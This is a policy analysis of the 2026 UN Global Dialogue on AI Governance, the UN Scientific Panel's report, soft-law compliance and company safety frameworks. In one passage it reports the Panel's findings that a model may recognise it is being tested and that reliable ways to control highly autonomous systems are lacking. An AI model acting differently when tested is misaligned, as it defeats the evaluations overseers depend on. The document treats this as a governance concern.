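The people who sent written suggestions were far more varied than Britain's guests at Bletchley Park. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than any other kind of participant. The sample is still lopsided, because people who answer a UN consultation usually think the UN should have a role.

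Governments put help with computing power, data and skills first, while most other groups chose safety. For example, an education ministry that cannot afford to run a good model in its schools wants help to get one, while a parents' association in the same country may care more about what the model will tell children. Respondents also gave high priority to transparency, accountability and human oversight.

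ITU described continuing the process as an area of consensus because more than 500 submissions asked for it. Those submissions were only about a third of the total, and many of the others may not have mentioned the subject, so "consensus" is too strong.

The organisers also asked what would make the first meeting a success. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), an alliance of campaign and research groups, wanted a targeted agenda grounded in international law, a real role for people outside government, and more coherence among the many AI processes. It did not get the targeted agenda. López and Tammsaar grouped most of the Assembly's seven subjects into four themes, one of which ranged from AI's economic effects to its effects on language. They also put safety and interoperability in one session of just under three hours, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*.

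### Who came to Geneva

Reported attendance figures for the meeting differ widely. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. EJIL: Talk!, citing the UN's website, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. According to the Global Network Initiative, the Co-Chairs spoke shortly after the meeting of 2,200 people from over 100 countries.

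The organisers may have counted registrations in one case and people present in another. The figure of 163 is the most useful because it is clear whether a government sent a delegation. It means about five in six UN members took part, including many that had joined none of the earlier AI initiatives outside the UN.

Participants had few chances to talk to one another. The thematic sessions opened with a panel discussion, followed by remarks from governments and others who had signed up in advance, according to the United Nations. Ministers and heads of delegation had 90 minutes for their statements on the second afternoon. Another 90 minutes went to a "Dialogue of Dialogues" on how the meeting fitted in with other AI forums, according to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

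In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of campaign groups complained that governments had engaged too little with everyone else directly, and that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part in the meeting. Some of their requests were basic, such as help with visas and two weeks' notice of changes to a panel.

### What governments said

Guterres opened with four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines (uses of AI that governments would forbid outright), capacity and transparency. Tanner and colleagues report that he also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He called for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Assembly had excluded military AI from the Dialogue. Governments did not have to respond to any of these proposals. Tammsaar hoped that Geneva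 would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference where governments completed the UN Charter.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House's science and technology office. In Tanner and colleagues' summary, she talked about adopting AI, economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment". Aneja and Gupta write of the "absence" of the United States, which is literally wrong, but they also describe the country as peripheral to the meeting. That is fairer, since the United States has most of the world's AI computing power but sent an adviser to a meeting that more than 60 ministers attended.

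Roberto Viola, the European Commission's senior official for digital policy, spoke for the EU. He argued that countries need a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. His warning assumes that countries will undercut each other's safeguards unless they cooperate. Strickland's themes suggest a different worry, that rules will slow down the people who build and use AI.

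The legal blog EJIL: Talk! also described a division over human rights. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Türkiye, Japan and the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, a coalition that China and Zambia launched in 2024, also left out human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all asked for human-centric AI "grounded in international human rights law".

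The evidence for that division is weaker than it looks. Uruguay, a member of the Group of 77, cited human rights law when it spoke for itself. Every member of the group also let resolution 78/265 pass in 2024, which called for an end to the use of AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The bloc's more than 130 countries have to agree on its speeches, so a subject can be left out because a few members dislike it or because the rest consider it less urgent than computing power. The omission is therefore good evidence of the group's priorities, which match the governments' answers in the consultation, but weak evidence that its members reject human rights.

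The same scholars were more persuasive about where governments might agree. Giving every country access to AI and the ability to govern it was a recurring theme in the statements. The scholars thought this theme could lead to some commitments because it fits the UN's work on development. But they found very little about which forum should prevent AI development from threatening peace or security.

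Access is popular because a government can ask for it without accepting any rule about its own conduct, but it still involves hard choices. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes countries that must choose between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and adapt. A health ministry that downloads a model can keep patients' records in the country, and the developer cannot cut it off later. But anyone else who downloads the model can strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. Developing countries that gain better access to AI will have to accept either these risks or dependence on a developer that can cut them off.

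### The Panel's preliminary report

The Panel published its first report on 1 July, less than five months after the Assembly had appointed its members. It covers seven areas, from AI science to child safety. Some of its main findings concern how fast the technology is changing:

- On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that researchers wrote to be hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.
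- On engineering tasks from AI research, agents outperformed human researchers when the work took up to two hours, though their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks.
- Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, with the help of advanced AI models, against 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers can use the same ability to find bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

The Panel's best-known figure is that the length of task AI agents can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, doubles every four to seven months. An agent that can manage a one-hour task today could in two years manage one of about 11 hours at the slower rate, or 64 hours at the faster rate. A government that planned for the slower rate would be badly unprepared for the faster one.

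The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that three-quarters of computing power is in the United States. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of these models. The supply chain is even more concentrated, with single firms holding 80% or more of the world market at several steps. One of these firms is ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Panel also repeated the overstated claim that 118 countries take no part in major AI governance discussions.

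The Panel believes that access to AI brings limited benefits on its own. AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, and this prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat patients. The technology can be dangerous where nobody has adapted it. For example, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

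The most serious findings for governments concern testing. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test. It may also recognise that it is being tested, as Bengio's earlier report had warned. The Panel wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there are not yet reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

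The Bletchley Declaration had raised these concerns, and the General Assembly had kept such language out of its resolutions on AI. The Panel brought them to most of the world's governments when it presented its report in Geneva. But the 40 experts wrote the report in their personal capacity, so no government has to defend its contents.

The Panel could not say with confidence whether gains on individual tasks will add up to faster economic growth, or how AI will affect jobs. Employment among young Americans in exposed occupations has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The Panel also could not say how far AI increases the risk that private groups will make biological or chemical weapons, although studies show that AI is lowering the expertise they need. Governments that wait for proof of this risk may act too late, a problem the Panel called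 the "evidence dilemma".

### A report without recommendations

Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies. According to Tanner and colleagues, they argued that doing so would politicise the evidence. The Assembly had also asked for a "non-prescriptive" report. Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, said they saw the report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that do not develop AI.

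The Panel came close to giving advice. It wrote that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and that the most urgent shift in governance is from moderating content to regulating the design of the systems that spread it. The Panel kept to its mandate because it did not recommend specific laws, but a government that opposes new AI laws would reasonably read these sentences as recommendations.

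The Panel also started from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for cross-border risks of this scale, and it described a UN platform as "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. These views may well be right, but scientific evidence can't settle them, and the UN created the Panel.

### The argument over the Panel's independence

Guterres introduced the Panel's members as the first global, "fully independent" scientific body of its kind, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). ITU went further in its press release, calling them independent of any government, company or institution, "including the United Nations". A week after the report came out, Tucker and colleagues argued that it did not establish that independence.

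Tucker and colleagues' most practical objection was about money and interests. The Panel named its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. It did not publish how much each gave, whether the gifts were in cash or in kind, what conditions came with them, or its members' declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was "not evidence of capture", but said outsiders have no way to check.

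The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. The Panel broke no rule, because the Assembly had not required the declarations to be public. But the Panel's experts warn about the power of a few rich countries and companies while accepting money from three rich governments and a technology fortune, so they have more reason than most to publish their declarations.

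Tucker and colleagues also objected to how the Panel handled disagreement. The Assembly wanted a summary of existing research, and the Panel described its own task as documenting both consensus and disagreement. But its 40 members, who come from many disciplines and regions, published a "broad consensus" with a note that no member had to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which points were contested or by how many members. A sentence such as "six members considered this risk overstated" would be more useful to a minister than a paragraph that leaves out the disagreement.

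The critics wrote that the Panel criticises companies for testing their own models but then relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them, including the estimate of doubling times. This complaint is weaker for that estimate, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models but does not develop them. It is stronger for the Panel's examples of AI finding software flaws, since some of the models involved were available only to partners the developers had chosen.

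They were also unsure why the Panel gave so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and so little to the everyday harms of existing systems. Bletchley drew the same criticism, but it is less convincing here because four of the seven areas deal mainly with matters such as health, jobs, human rights and children. The critics make a stronger point when they say the Panel should explain how it chose and ranked its topics.

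The Panel had already addressed whether governments could filter its reports, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. Tucker and colleagues found this unclear, but the Panel stated in its report that it had exercised full discretion over the content. Although this is only the Panel's assurance, it is consistent with the Assembly's rules, which give governments no vote on the text. CFR reports that during the negotiations, the bloc of developing countries wanted governments to have a loose way of guiding the Panel, and richer countries strongly opposed any such channel.

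Guterres and ITU gave their assurances before the criticism appeared, so neither answers it. Tucker and colleagues proposed that the Panel publish its methods, the records of its discussions and its disagreements. They also wanted a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a firm separation from the UN's digital office, which houses the Panel's secretariat and has its own policy aims. The Panel could publish its methods, records and disagreements by itself at little cost. Pooled funding is harder because governments would have to pay into a common fund after insisting that the Panel use existing resources.

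Salvaggio (2026) made a different criticism in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objecting that the Panel obscures the people behind the technology. He did find one sentence sensible, in which the Panel traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The Panel's wording elsewhere supports his objection, as in the heading "Artificial intelligence leaves most languages behind". Companies decide which languages to train their models in, and a government that wants models to work in Tigrinya needs to know which companies to ask.

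### What the Co-Chairs wrote down

In their summary, published on 8 September, López and Tammsaar described four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The table lists each area and what its wording leaves open.

| Subject | What the Co-Chairs recorded | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | AI holds great promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, "not access alone" | Which risks matter most, and who does the weighing |
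| Divides between countries | Gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, so investment and access to technology are "essential" | Who pays, how much and by when |
| Human rights | Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, "must be considered" at every stage of an AI system's life | What a government or company has to stop doing |
| Cooperation | Governments and other groups need to work together on AI, and the UN is well placed to host them because every state belongs to it | Who does the work between meetings |

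Nobody is responsible for any of these tasks, and the Co-Chairs set no dates or funding for them. A country could agree with all four points without changing anything. The last point is partly circular, because the Co-Chairs call for stronger cooperation in order to "identify areas of possible convergence".

The omissions from the four points are the best guide to what governments still dispute. The words "safety", "transparency", "accountability" and "oversight" do not appear, although two of the four themes in Geneva covered them and most groups outside government had put safety first. The points also leave out the Panel's warnings about catastrophe and control, and red lines, which Guterres had made one of his four priorities. The five civil society coalitions had asked the Co-Chairs to list uses that governments should ban or suspend, such as mass surveillance with biometric data and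 AI that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to build.

The point on human rights is also weaker than what governments had already accepted. The Co-Chairs' summary says only that rights must be considered, whereas resolution 78/265 calls on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights. The resolution still stands, because states did not negotiate the summary, but a delegate who wants firm language would do better to quote the resolution.

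Capacity-building did much better, appearing in two of the Co-Chairs' four points. Their phrase about access echoes the Panel's finding that access to AI tools does not by itself produce equal benefits. The Panel may have influenced them here, though governments had been asking for capacity-building since the consultations began. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the Dialogue that governments should carry out their existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress, but the Co-Chairs' wording provides for neither.

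Child protection is the subject closest to a practical result. Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation singled it out among the recurring themes in the summary. The Panel had cited an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes, and it plans a separate brief on AI and children. Guterres's proposed pledge could give governments and companies something to sign. Few governments would oppose the aim, so agreement on it would be weak evidence that the Dialogue can settle harder questions.

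### How others judged the meeting

The most favourable account is Tanner and colleagues' report of a private discussion among officials and experts in July. Several participants called Geneva a glass half full. They thought the Panel had extended the UN's work on AI from capacity-building into safety and security, and more than one saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape global AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and the way forward unclear.

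The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* was also positive, and reported that speakers agreed the UN is the critical venue for bringing these debates together. People who had travelled to a UN meeting were likely to think so. The American government, which had voted against the Panel's members in February, would not have agreed.

Aneja and Gupta gave the Co-Chairs credit for consulting widely and for not taking the Dialogue's usefulness for granted. They also thought the meeting brought concerns that campaigners had raised for years, such as the power of a few technology companies, into a high-level forum. Their main criticism was that researchers and affected communities had already documented many of the harms, so the hard part is acting on the evidence. They faulted the Dialogue for assuming that more access to AI is always good, and for saying too little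 about which companies and governments cause the harm.

They noted that AI in warfare and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the discussions. The Assembly had ruled out warfare as a topic, so the Co-Chairs could not have put it on the agenda. But resolution 79/325 did not prevent delegates from discussing surveillance, the Panel had described how AI expands governments' capacity to monitor whole populations, and there was a separate session on human rights. Governments that use such systems had little reason to raise the subject, and the format gave others no way to make them answer.

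## Why would a non-binding declaration constrain anyone?

Neither the governments at Bletchley Park nor the delegates in Geneva could hold one another accountable. Private companies rarely accept such arrangements. Guzman and Meyer (2010) remark in *International Soft Law* that it would be surprising if General Motors made an agreement with its major suppliers that no court could enforce. States regularly make such agreements, including on subjects they care about a great deal.

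Lawyers and political scientists have argued for decades about whether such promises change what states do. Much of their evidence comes from treaties, which rarely have strong enforcement either.

### Why governments tend to keep their word

Chayes and Chayes (1993) make the classic case for optimism in *On Compliance*. They assume that governments generally keep their agreements, but admit that nobody can prove it. Proof would require deciding, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They still think the assumption is plausible, for three reasons.

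One reason governments comply with treaties is that they can't reassess every commitment each day, so officials follow the existing rule, and anyone who wants to break it has to persuade the others. Another is that governments join only agreements that suit them, after negotiations that can last years and can change what they think their interests are. The officials who negotiate a text also often have to run it afterwards. In the early years of the postwar trade rules, breaking a rule was personally embarrassing for the officials who had helped to write it. Finally, governments feel obliged to obey treaties because treaties are law.

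American missile defence in the 1980s shows how this can work. Congress insisted that tests of a space-based system respect the traditional reading of a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union, so the Defense Department set up a legal unit to review each test beforehand. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were secret, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted similar Soviet tests. The treaty affected how the Americans ran the programme but did not stop it.

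Chayes and Chayes think that when states do fall short, it is usually because of ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that social and economic change takes, and less often because of deliberate cheating. Their critics Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, summarise the proposed remedy as managing the problem by settling disputes, giving technical and financial help and making each state's conduct more visible, with little use of punishment.

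Some of this applies to soft law. Once a ministry has an office and a budget for testing AI models, its staff will probably keep testing them whether or not a treaty requires it. But officials have no sense of legal obligation to follow a declaration, and ignoring one breaks no law.

Chayes and Chayes also defend vague agreements, because a loose commitment may be the start of more serious attention to a problem. The most charitable reading of the Bletchley Declaration is that it was such a start. The AI summits have not supported that reading so far, since the thresholds that ministers in Seoul set out to define never appeared.

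### Why choose a promise that nobody can enforce?

Some scholars, including Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, also call an agreement soft if its obligations are imprecise, as the Bletchley Declaration's are.

Soft law appeals to governments because it is quicker to agree on, limits their freedom less, and lets countries with different legal systems sign the same text. Guzman and Meyer add some less obvious reasons.

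Some agreements need no enforcement because everyone gains by doing what the others do. If most laboratories measure a model's hacking ability the same way, one that uses its own method only makes its results harder to sell abroad. Much of the work of the network of AI safety institutes involves agreements of this kind.

States may also fear that breaking an agreement will damage their reputation for reliability, provoke retaliation, or lead others to stop keeping their side. These consequences are more severe for a treaty, so a treaty deters more. But the harm to a state's reputation doesn't benefit the country it wronged, so parties that expect some breaches whatever they do may prefer an agreement that makes each breach less damaging. In *The Design of International Agreements*, Guzman applies the same reasoning to measures that make a promise more credible, which improve compliance by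 increasing what the parties lose when a breach occurs.

Soft law can also be useful when states are uncertain which rule is best, because departing from it has milder consequences than breaking a treaty. A state may depart from it to exploit its partners or to push them towards a better rule. This argument suits AI well, since if governments had written the tests for dangerous models into a treaty in 2023, they would probably be renegotiating it now.

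Reputation constrains states less than one might expect. States have thousands of commitments, so breaking one hardly affects how others see them. Outsiders often can't tell who is at fault. Retaliation also hurts the country that carries it out, so in a large group each state would rather leave it to others.

Pressure from inside a country may count for more. Campaigners can quote a declaration at their own ministers, and opposition parties can ask what the government has done about it. Xinyuan Dai, who studies treaty monitoring, includes such domestic pressure among the informal ways of enforcing an agreement, but also points out that nearly every way of securing compliance depends on information about who is complying. Campaigners can't criticise their government for failing to test a model, for example, if they can't find out whether it did.

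Guzman and Meyer also argue that soft law can sometimes change conduct more than a treaty would, because a state that gets others to agree to a non-binding text should have to accept stricter content in return. The governments at Bletchley Park gave up enforcement but got hardly any strict content in exchange.

### What high compliance can hide

Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with their agreements, but they don't think this shows that enforcement is unimportant. They imagine a school board member who wants to cut music funding. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and 15 in a district that has cut none. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces, just as states may comply because their agreements require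 little of them.

States choose which agreements to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating a promise they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how "deep" an agreement is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If it requires almost no change, compliance will be nearly perfect but won't show that the agreement affected what states did. Norland, the invented country that opened a testing office it had already paid for, is an example.

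Both sides of this disagreement can cite SALT II, the 1979 nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States never ratified the treaty, but both countries voluntarily kept to its limits for several years, as Guzman and Meyer recount. This suggests that soft law can work even on nuclear weapons. But the treaty allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%, according to Downs and colleagues, and its limits were easy to keep because they fitted the weapons programmes both countries already had.

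The political scientist Robert Keohane surveyed 200 years of American foreign relations and found only 40 interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient enough to raise a serious question about keeping it. Chayes and Chayes cite this as a sign that wilful breaches are rare, but the number would also be low if American governments had mostly made convenient commitments.

An agreement can also fail when every member complies. Chayes and Chayes themselves give the example of whaling quotas, which member states obeyed completely while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high.

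The critics' evidence has limits. They chose their cases as counterexamples, and they concede that some deep agreements have worked without much enforcement. They also write that new ideas, technologies and prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But they did establish that high compliance with a text as hard to break as the Bletchley Declaration is no evidence in its favour.

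### A race with numbers

The critics' worry is greatest where each state gains by breaking a promise that it wants the others to keep. Suppose Norland and Sudland both build advanced AI. Each can hold back, by testing its models properly before release, or race, by skipping the tests. A country that races gains 4 points in sales and prestige, but it also causes 3 points of harm to itself and 3 to the other country, for example because criminals in either country can use its unsafe model.

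If only Norland races, it gains 4 and suffers 3, so it ends up at 1, while Sudland gains nothing and ends up at minus 3. If both race, each gains 4 and suffers 6, so each ends up at minus 2. The table gives Norland's result first and Sudland's second.

| | Sudland holds back | Sudland races |
|---|---|---|
| Norland holds back | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| Norland races | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Norland does better by racing whatever Sudland does. If Sudland holds back, racing gives Norland 1 instead of 0, and if Sudland races, it gives Norland minus 2 instead of minus 3. Sudland reasons the same way, so both race and get minus 2, although both could have had 0 by holding back. Signing a declaration in favour of holding back doesn't change these payoffs.

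Now suppose that a country caught racing faces a penalty of 5. If the chance of detection is 25%, the expected penalty is 1.25, more than the 1 gained by racing, so both countries hold back. If the chance is 10%, the expected penalty is 0.5, and racing is still the better choice. The break-even chance of detection is 20%.

Soft law tends to carry smaller penalties. If the only penalty is embarrassment worth 2, the chance of detection has to exceed 50% to deter racing. If the embarrassment is worth less than 1, even certain detection won't deter anyone. A larger gain from racing also makes deterrence harder. If the gain rises from 4 to 5, the margin doubles, and the penalty of 5 works only if detection is more than 40% likely.

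Unlike Norland and Sudland, real governments deal with each other repeatedly, which can make cooperation easier. A country that breaks its word gains 1 today, but if its rival notices and races from then on, both lose 2 in every later round. The threat of retaliation has limits, however. In a model by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Threatening two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. And a government that expects to win the AI race once and for all may not worry about later rounds.

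Countries are also unequal. If Norland is ahead and gains 7 from racing, it ends up at plus 1 even when both race, so it would rather both race than both hold back. To change that, Sudland would have to offer it something more than its own restraint. Ostland, which builds no AI, may lose 3 from each country that races while gaining nothing, and it can't threaten to race in response. Most UN members are in Ostland's position.

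Governments also do not weigh everyone's gains and losses equally. If companies gain the 4 while the public bears the harm, a minister who listens mainly to companies will want to race even more. Downs and colleagues think something like this explains why trade agreements set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough for leaders to cheat when a powerful industry demands it.

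Finally, the harm may fall mainly on the country that causes it. Suppose racing does 5 units of harm to the racer and only 1 to its rival. If racing then leaves the racer 1 unit worse off overall, a sensible government holds back without any agreement. A government that races anyway has probably underestimated the harm, and shared evidence could change its mind. A scientific report can therefore do a lot about AI risks that fall mainly at home, such as faulty software in a country's own hospitals, but much less about risks that fall mainly on other countries.

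### Bank rules and cyber norms

Non-binding standards probably have their best record in banking. The Basel Committee, which brings together central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards for how much of their own money banks must have available to absorb losses. Under its charter, its decisions "do not have legal force" (Basel Committee). Yet countries, including many non-members, have written the standards into their own law, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, a book chapter.

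The final part of Basel III, the package of bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, was due to start on 1 January 2023. The Basel Committee reported that by October 2025 the new rules on credit risk (the risk that borrowers don't repay) were in effect in around 80% of the 27 member jurisdictions, and those on market risk (the risk of trading losses) in nearly 40%. Many members were years late, but their progress could be measured, and it is hard to think of a declaration on AI for which that is true.

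Members also check one another's laws. Reviewers have found 98 flaws in national versions of the rules, and governments have fixed most of them, though some have been slow (*Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*). This is better evidence of an effect than the adoption figures, because many countries would have tightened their banking laws after 2008 anyway. A government that rewrites a new rule after foreign reviewers find a fault in it is probably responding to the review. The reviewers' grades are public, and in December 2025 Britain's rules on stable funding were graded "largely compliant", one notch below the top (Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025)).

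The system is weakest where the race model predicts. When a leading financial centre hesitates, its competitors have a reason to hesitate too. Britain delayed the final rules by a year, to January 2027, while it waited for clarity about American plans (JD Supra's *Prudential Regulation in 2026*). American regulators published their proposals only on 19 March 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*. On 9 March, the governors and supervisors who oversee the Committee reported that about 75% of jurisdictions had adopted the standards or were about to, up from about 70% in May 2025 (MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026)).

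Banking is also easier to govern than AI in one respect. A country with reckless banks usually suffers first when they fail, so its supervisors have their own reasons to want most of these rules.

Cyberattacks are a harder case, because the attacker's own citizens rarely suffer. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that a state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. That December the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report, and the same month hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and others. Russia denied involvement.

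If the prosecutors are right, a state whose own expert had agreed to the norm broke it within months. Nobody had the job of investigating for the UN, the accusation took almost five years, and the accused officers were out of reach. In the race model's terms, both the chance of detection and the penalty were small. The norms still have some use, since governments endorsed them again in 2021 and can cite them when they accuse one another, but this falls far short of restraining states.

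### When soft law has worked

Precise wording helps because it lets an outsider recognise a breach. A supervisor can compare a bank's capital with a specified figure. The words "contrary to its obligations under international law" in the cyber norm give an accused state a legal argument before anyone has looked at the evidence. Phrases such as "as appropriate" in the Bletchley Declaration give its signatories similar room to dispute a breach.

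A promise is much easier to monitor if it concerns something visible. Downs and colleagues give the example of oil tankers, which had to limit the oil they discharged at sea. Between 1954 and 1978, discharges ran at three to 30 times the legal limit because inspectors could hardly catch ships in mid-ocean. From 1978, governments instead required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which kept seawater from mixing with leftover oil. Port officials could see the tanks, and compliance became almost perfect even though the equipment was expensive. The equivalent in AI might be a published test result from an outside laboratory, which is easier to check than a promise to develop models responsibly.

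The tanker case also shows how a large financial penalty can affect compliance. A ship without the right certificate risked detention in port, which cost about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. Because the treaty was binding, the case isn't direct evidence about voluntary promises. But individual ports imposed the penalty without needing a world court, and governments could attach similar consequences to soft law. For instance, a government that buys AI systems could refuse to buy from companies that don't publish safety tests.

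Large groups find it harder to agree on consequences. Downs and colleagues suggest that this may be why deep agreements often have few members, though they say they don't know whether states must choose between depth and breadth. By this theory, the invitation-only summits should have achieved more than the UN.

The least noticed condition is that each government needs officials who will help carry out the agreement. Bank supervisors agree the Basel standards and then help put them into effect at home. They know the subject, have legal powers over banks, and will meet the same colleagues at the next review. Ministers who sign an AI declaration usually move on to other jobs, and most countries have no AI regulator to hand it to. The AI safety institutes come closest to the supervisors' role because they have the expertise and foreign contacts, but most of them cannot order a company to do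 anything.

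## Have AI companies kept their promises?

AI companies have made more precise promises than governments have. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish their safety rules by a deadline and described a situation in which they would stop building a model. Outsiders can easily check whether a company published its rules on time, but would struggle to check whether it kept its promise to stop building a model.

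Before the Bletchley summit, Britain encouraged AI companies to publish their safety policies, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described what a good policy would contain. A company would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each one, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if those safeguards were not in place. Anthropic had adopted the first policy of this kind in September 2023.

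### What the companies signed in Seoul

Sixteen companies were the first to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments), according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Ten were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. No Chinese company had joined the testing plan at Bletchley Park.

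Each company promised, among other things, to:

- publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on severe risks, by the Paris summit of February 2025
- set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them, and explain how it chose them
- say in advance what it would do if a model reached a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level
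- tell the public how it was carrying out these promises, and whether outsiders had any part in assessing the risks

Suppose a company sets its risk threshold at a model that could guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, and its testers find that a new model can do this. The company adds filters, but the testers still get useful answers in three out of ten attempts. If the company judges that the remaining risk exceeds its threshold and can't improve the filters, its promise requires it to shelve the model.

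In this example the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether three in ten is too many. The signatories agreed to seek advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They also agreed that the thresholds should fit any relevant international agreement. However, governments never produced the thresholds their ministers set out to define in Seoul.

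The companies said they might change their approaches as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly. They could also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. But they made no exception for competition, such as allowing a company to release a dangerous model because a rival was about to release a worse one.

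### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge by the Paris deadline. It gave six companies an F and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-minus.

Four more companies have since joined, for a total of 20. The table is based on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, the non-profit model tester whose estimates the UN Panel used.

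| | First 16 signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing AI policies but did not publish a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on its own devices. At least one company, xAI, was late. METR recorded its framework as a draft in an earlier version of the list, and xAI later replaced it with a finished one. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

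Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had written their policies before they signed in Seoul, so the Commitments cannot explain those three policies. The other seven companies in the first column published theirs after signing, and Microsoft and Amazon did so in the last days before the Paris summit. Those seven policies are probably the best evidence that an AI summit changed what companies do. Some of the companies might have written one anyway, because customers and regulators were starting to ask for it, but the timing suggests the deadline mattered.

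### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a document is the cheapest part of the pledge. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published frameworks as they stood in December 2025, and shows how much they differ on the harder parts:

- Nine contained capability thresholds, meaning descriptions of what a model would have to be able to do before the company needed stronger safeguards. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none.
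- Nine set conditions for halting a model's release.
- Eight set conditions for halting its development.
- Seven described how the company would make sure that its tests brought out everything a model could do.

Only six companies appear on both halting lists: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere is on neither. The difference between the two kinds of halt matters because a company that has promised only to keep a dangerous model from customers can still use it internally, and thieves can still steal it.

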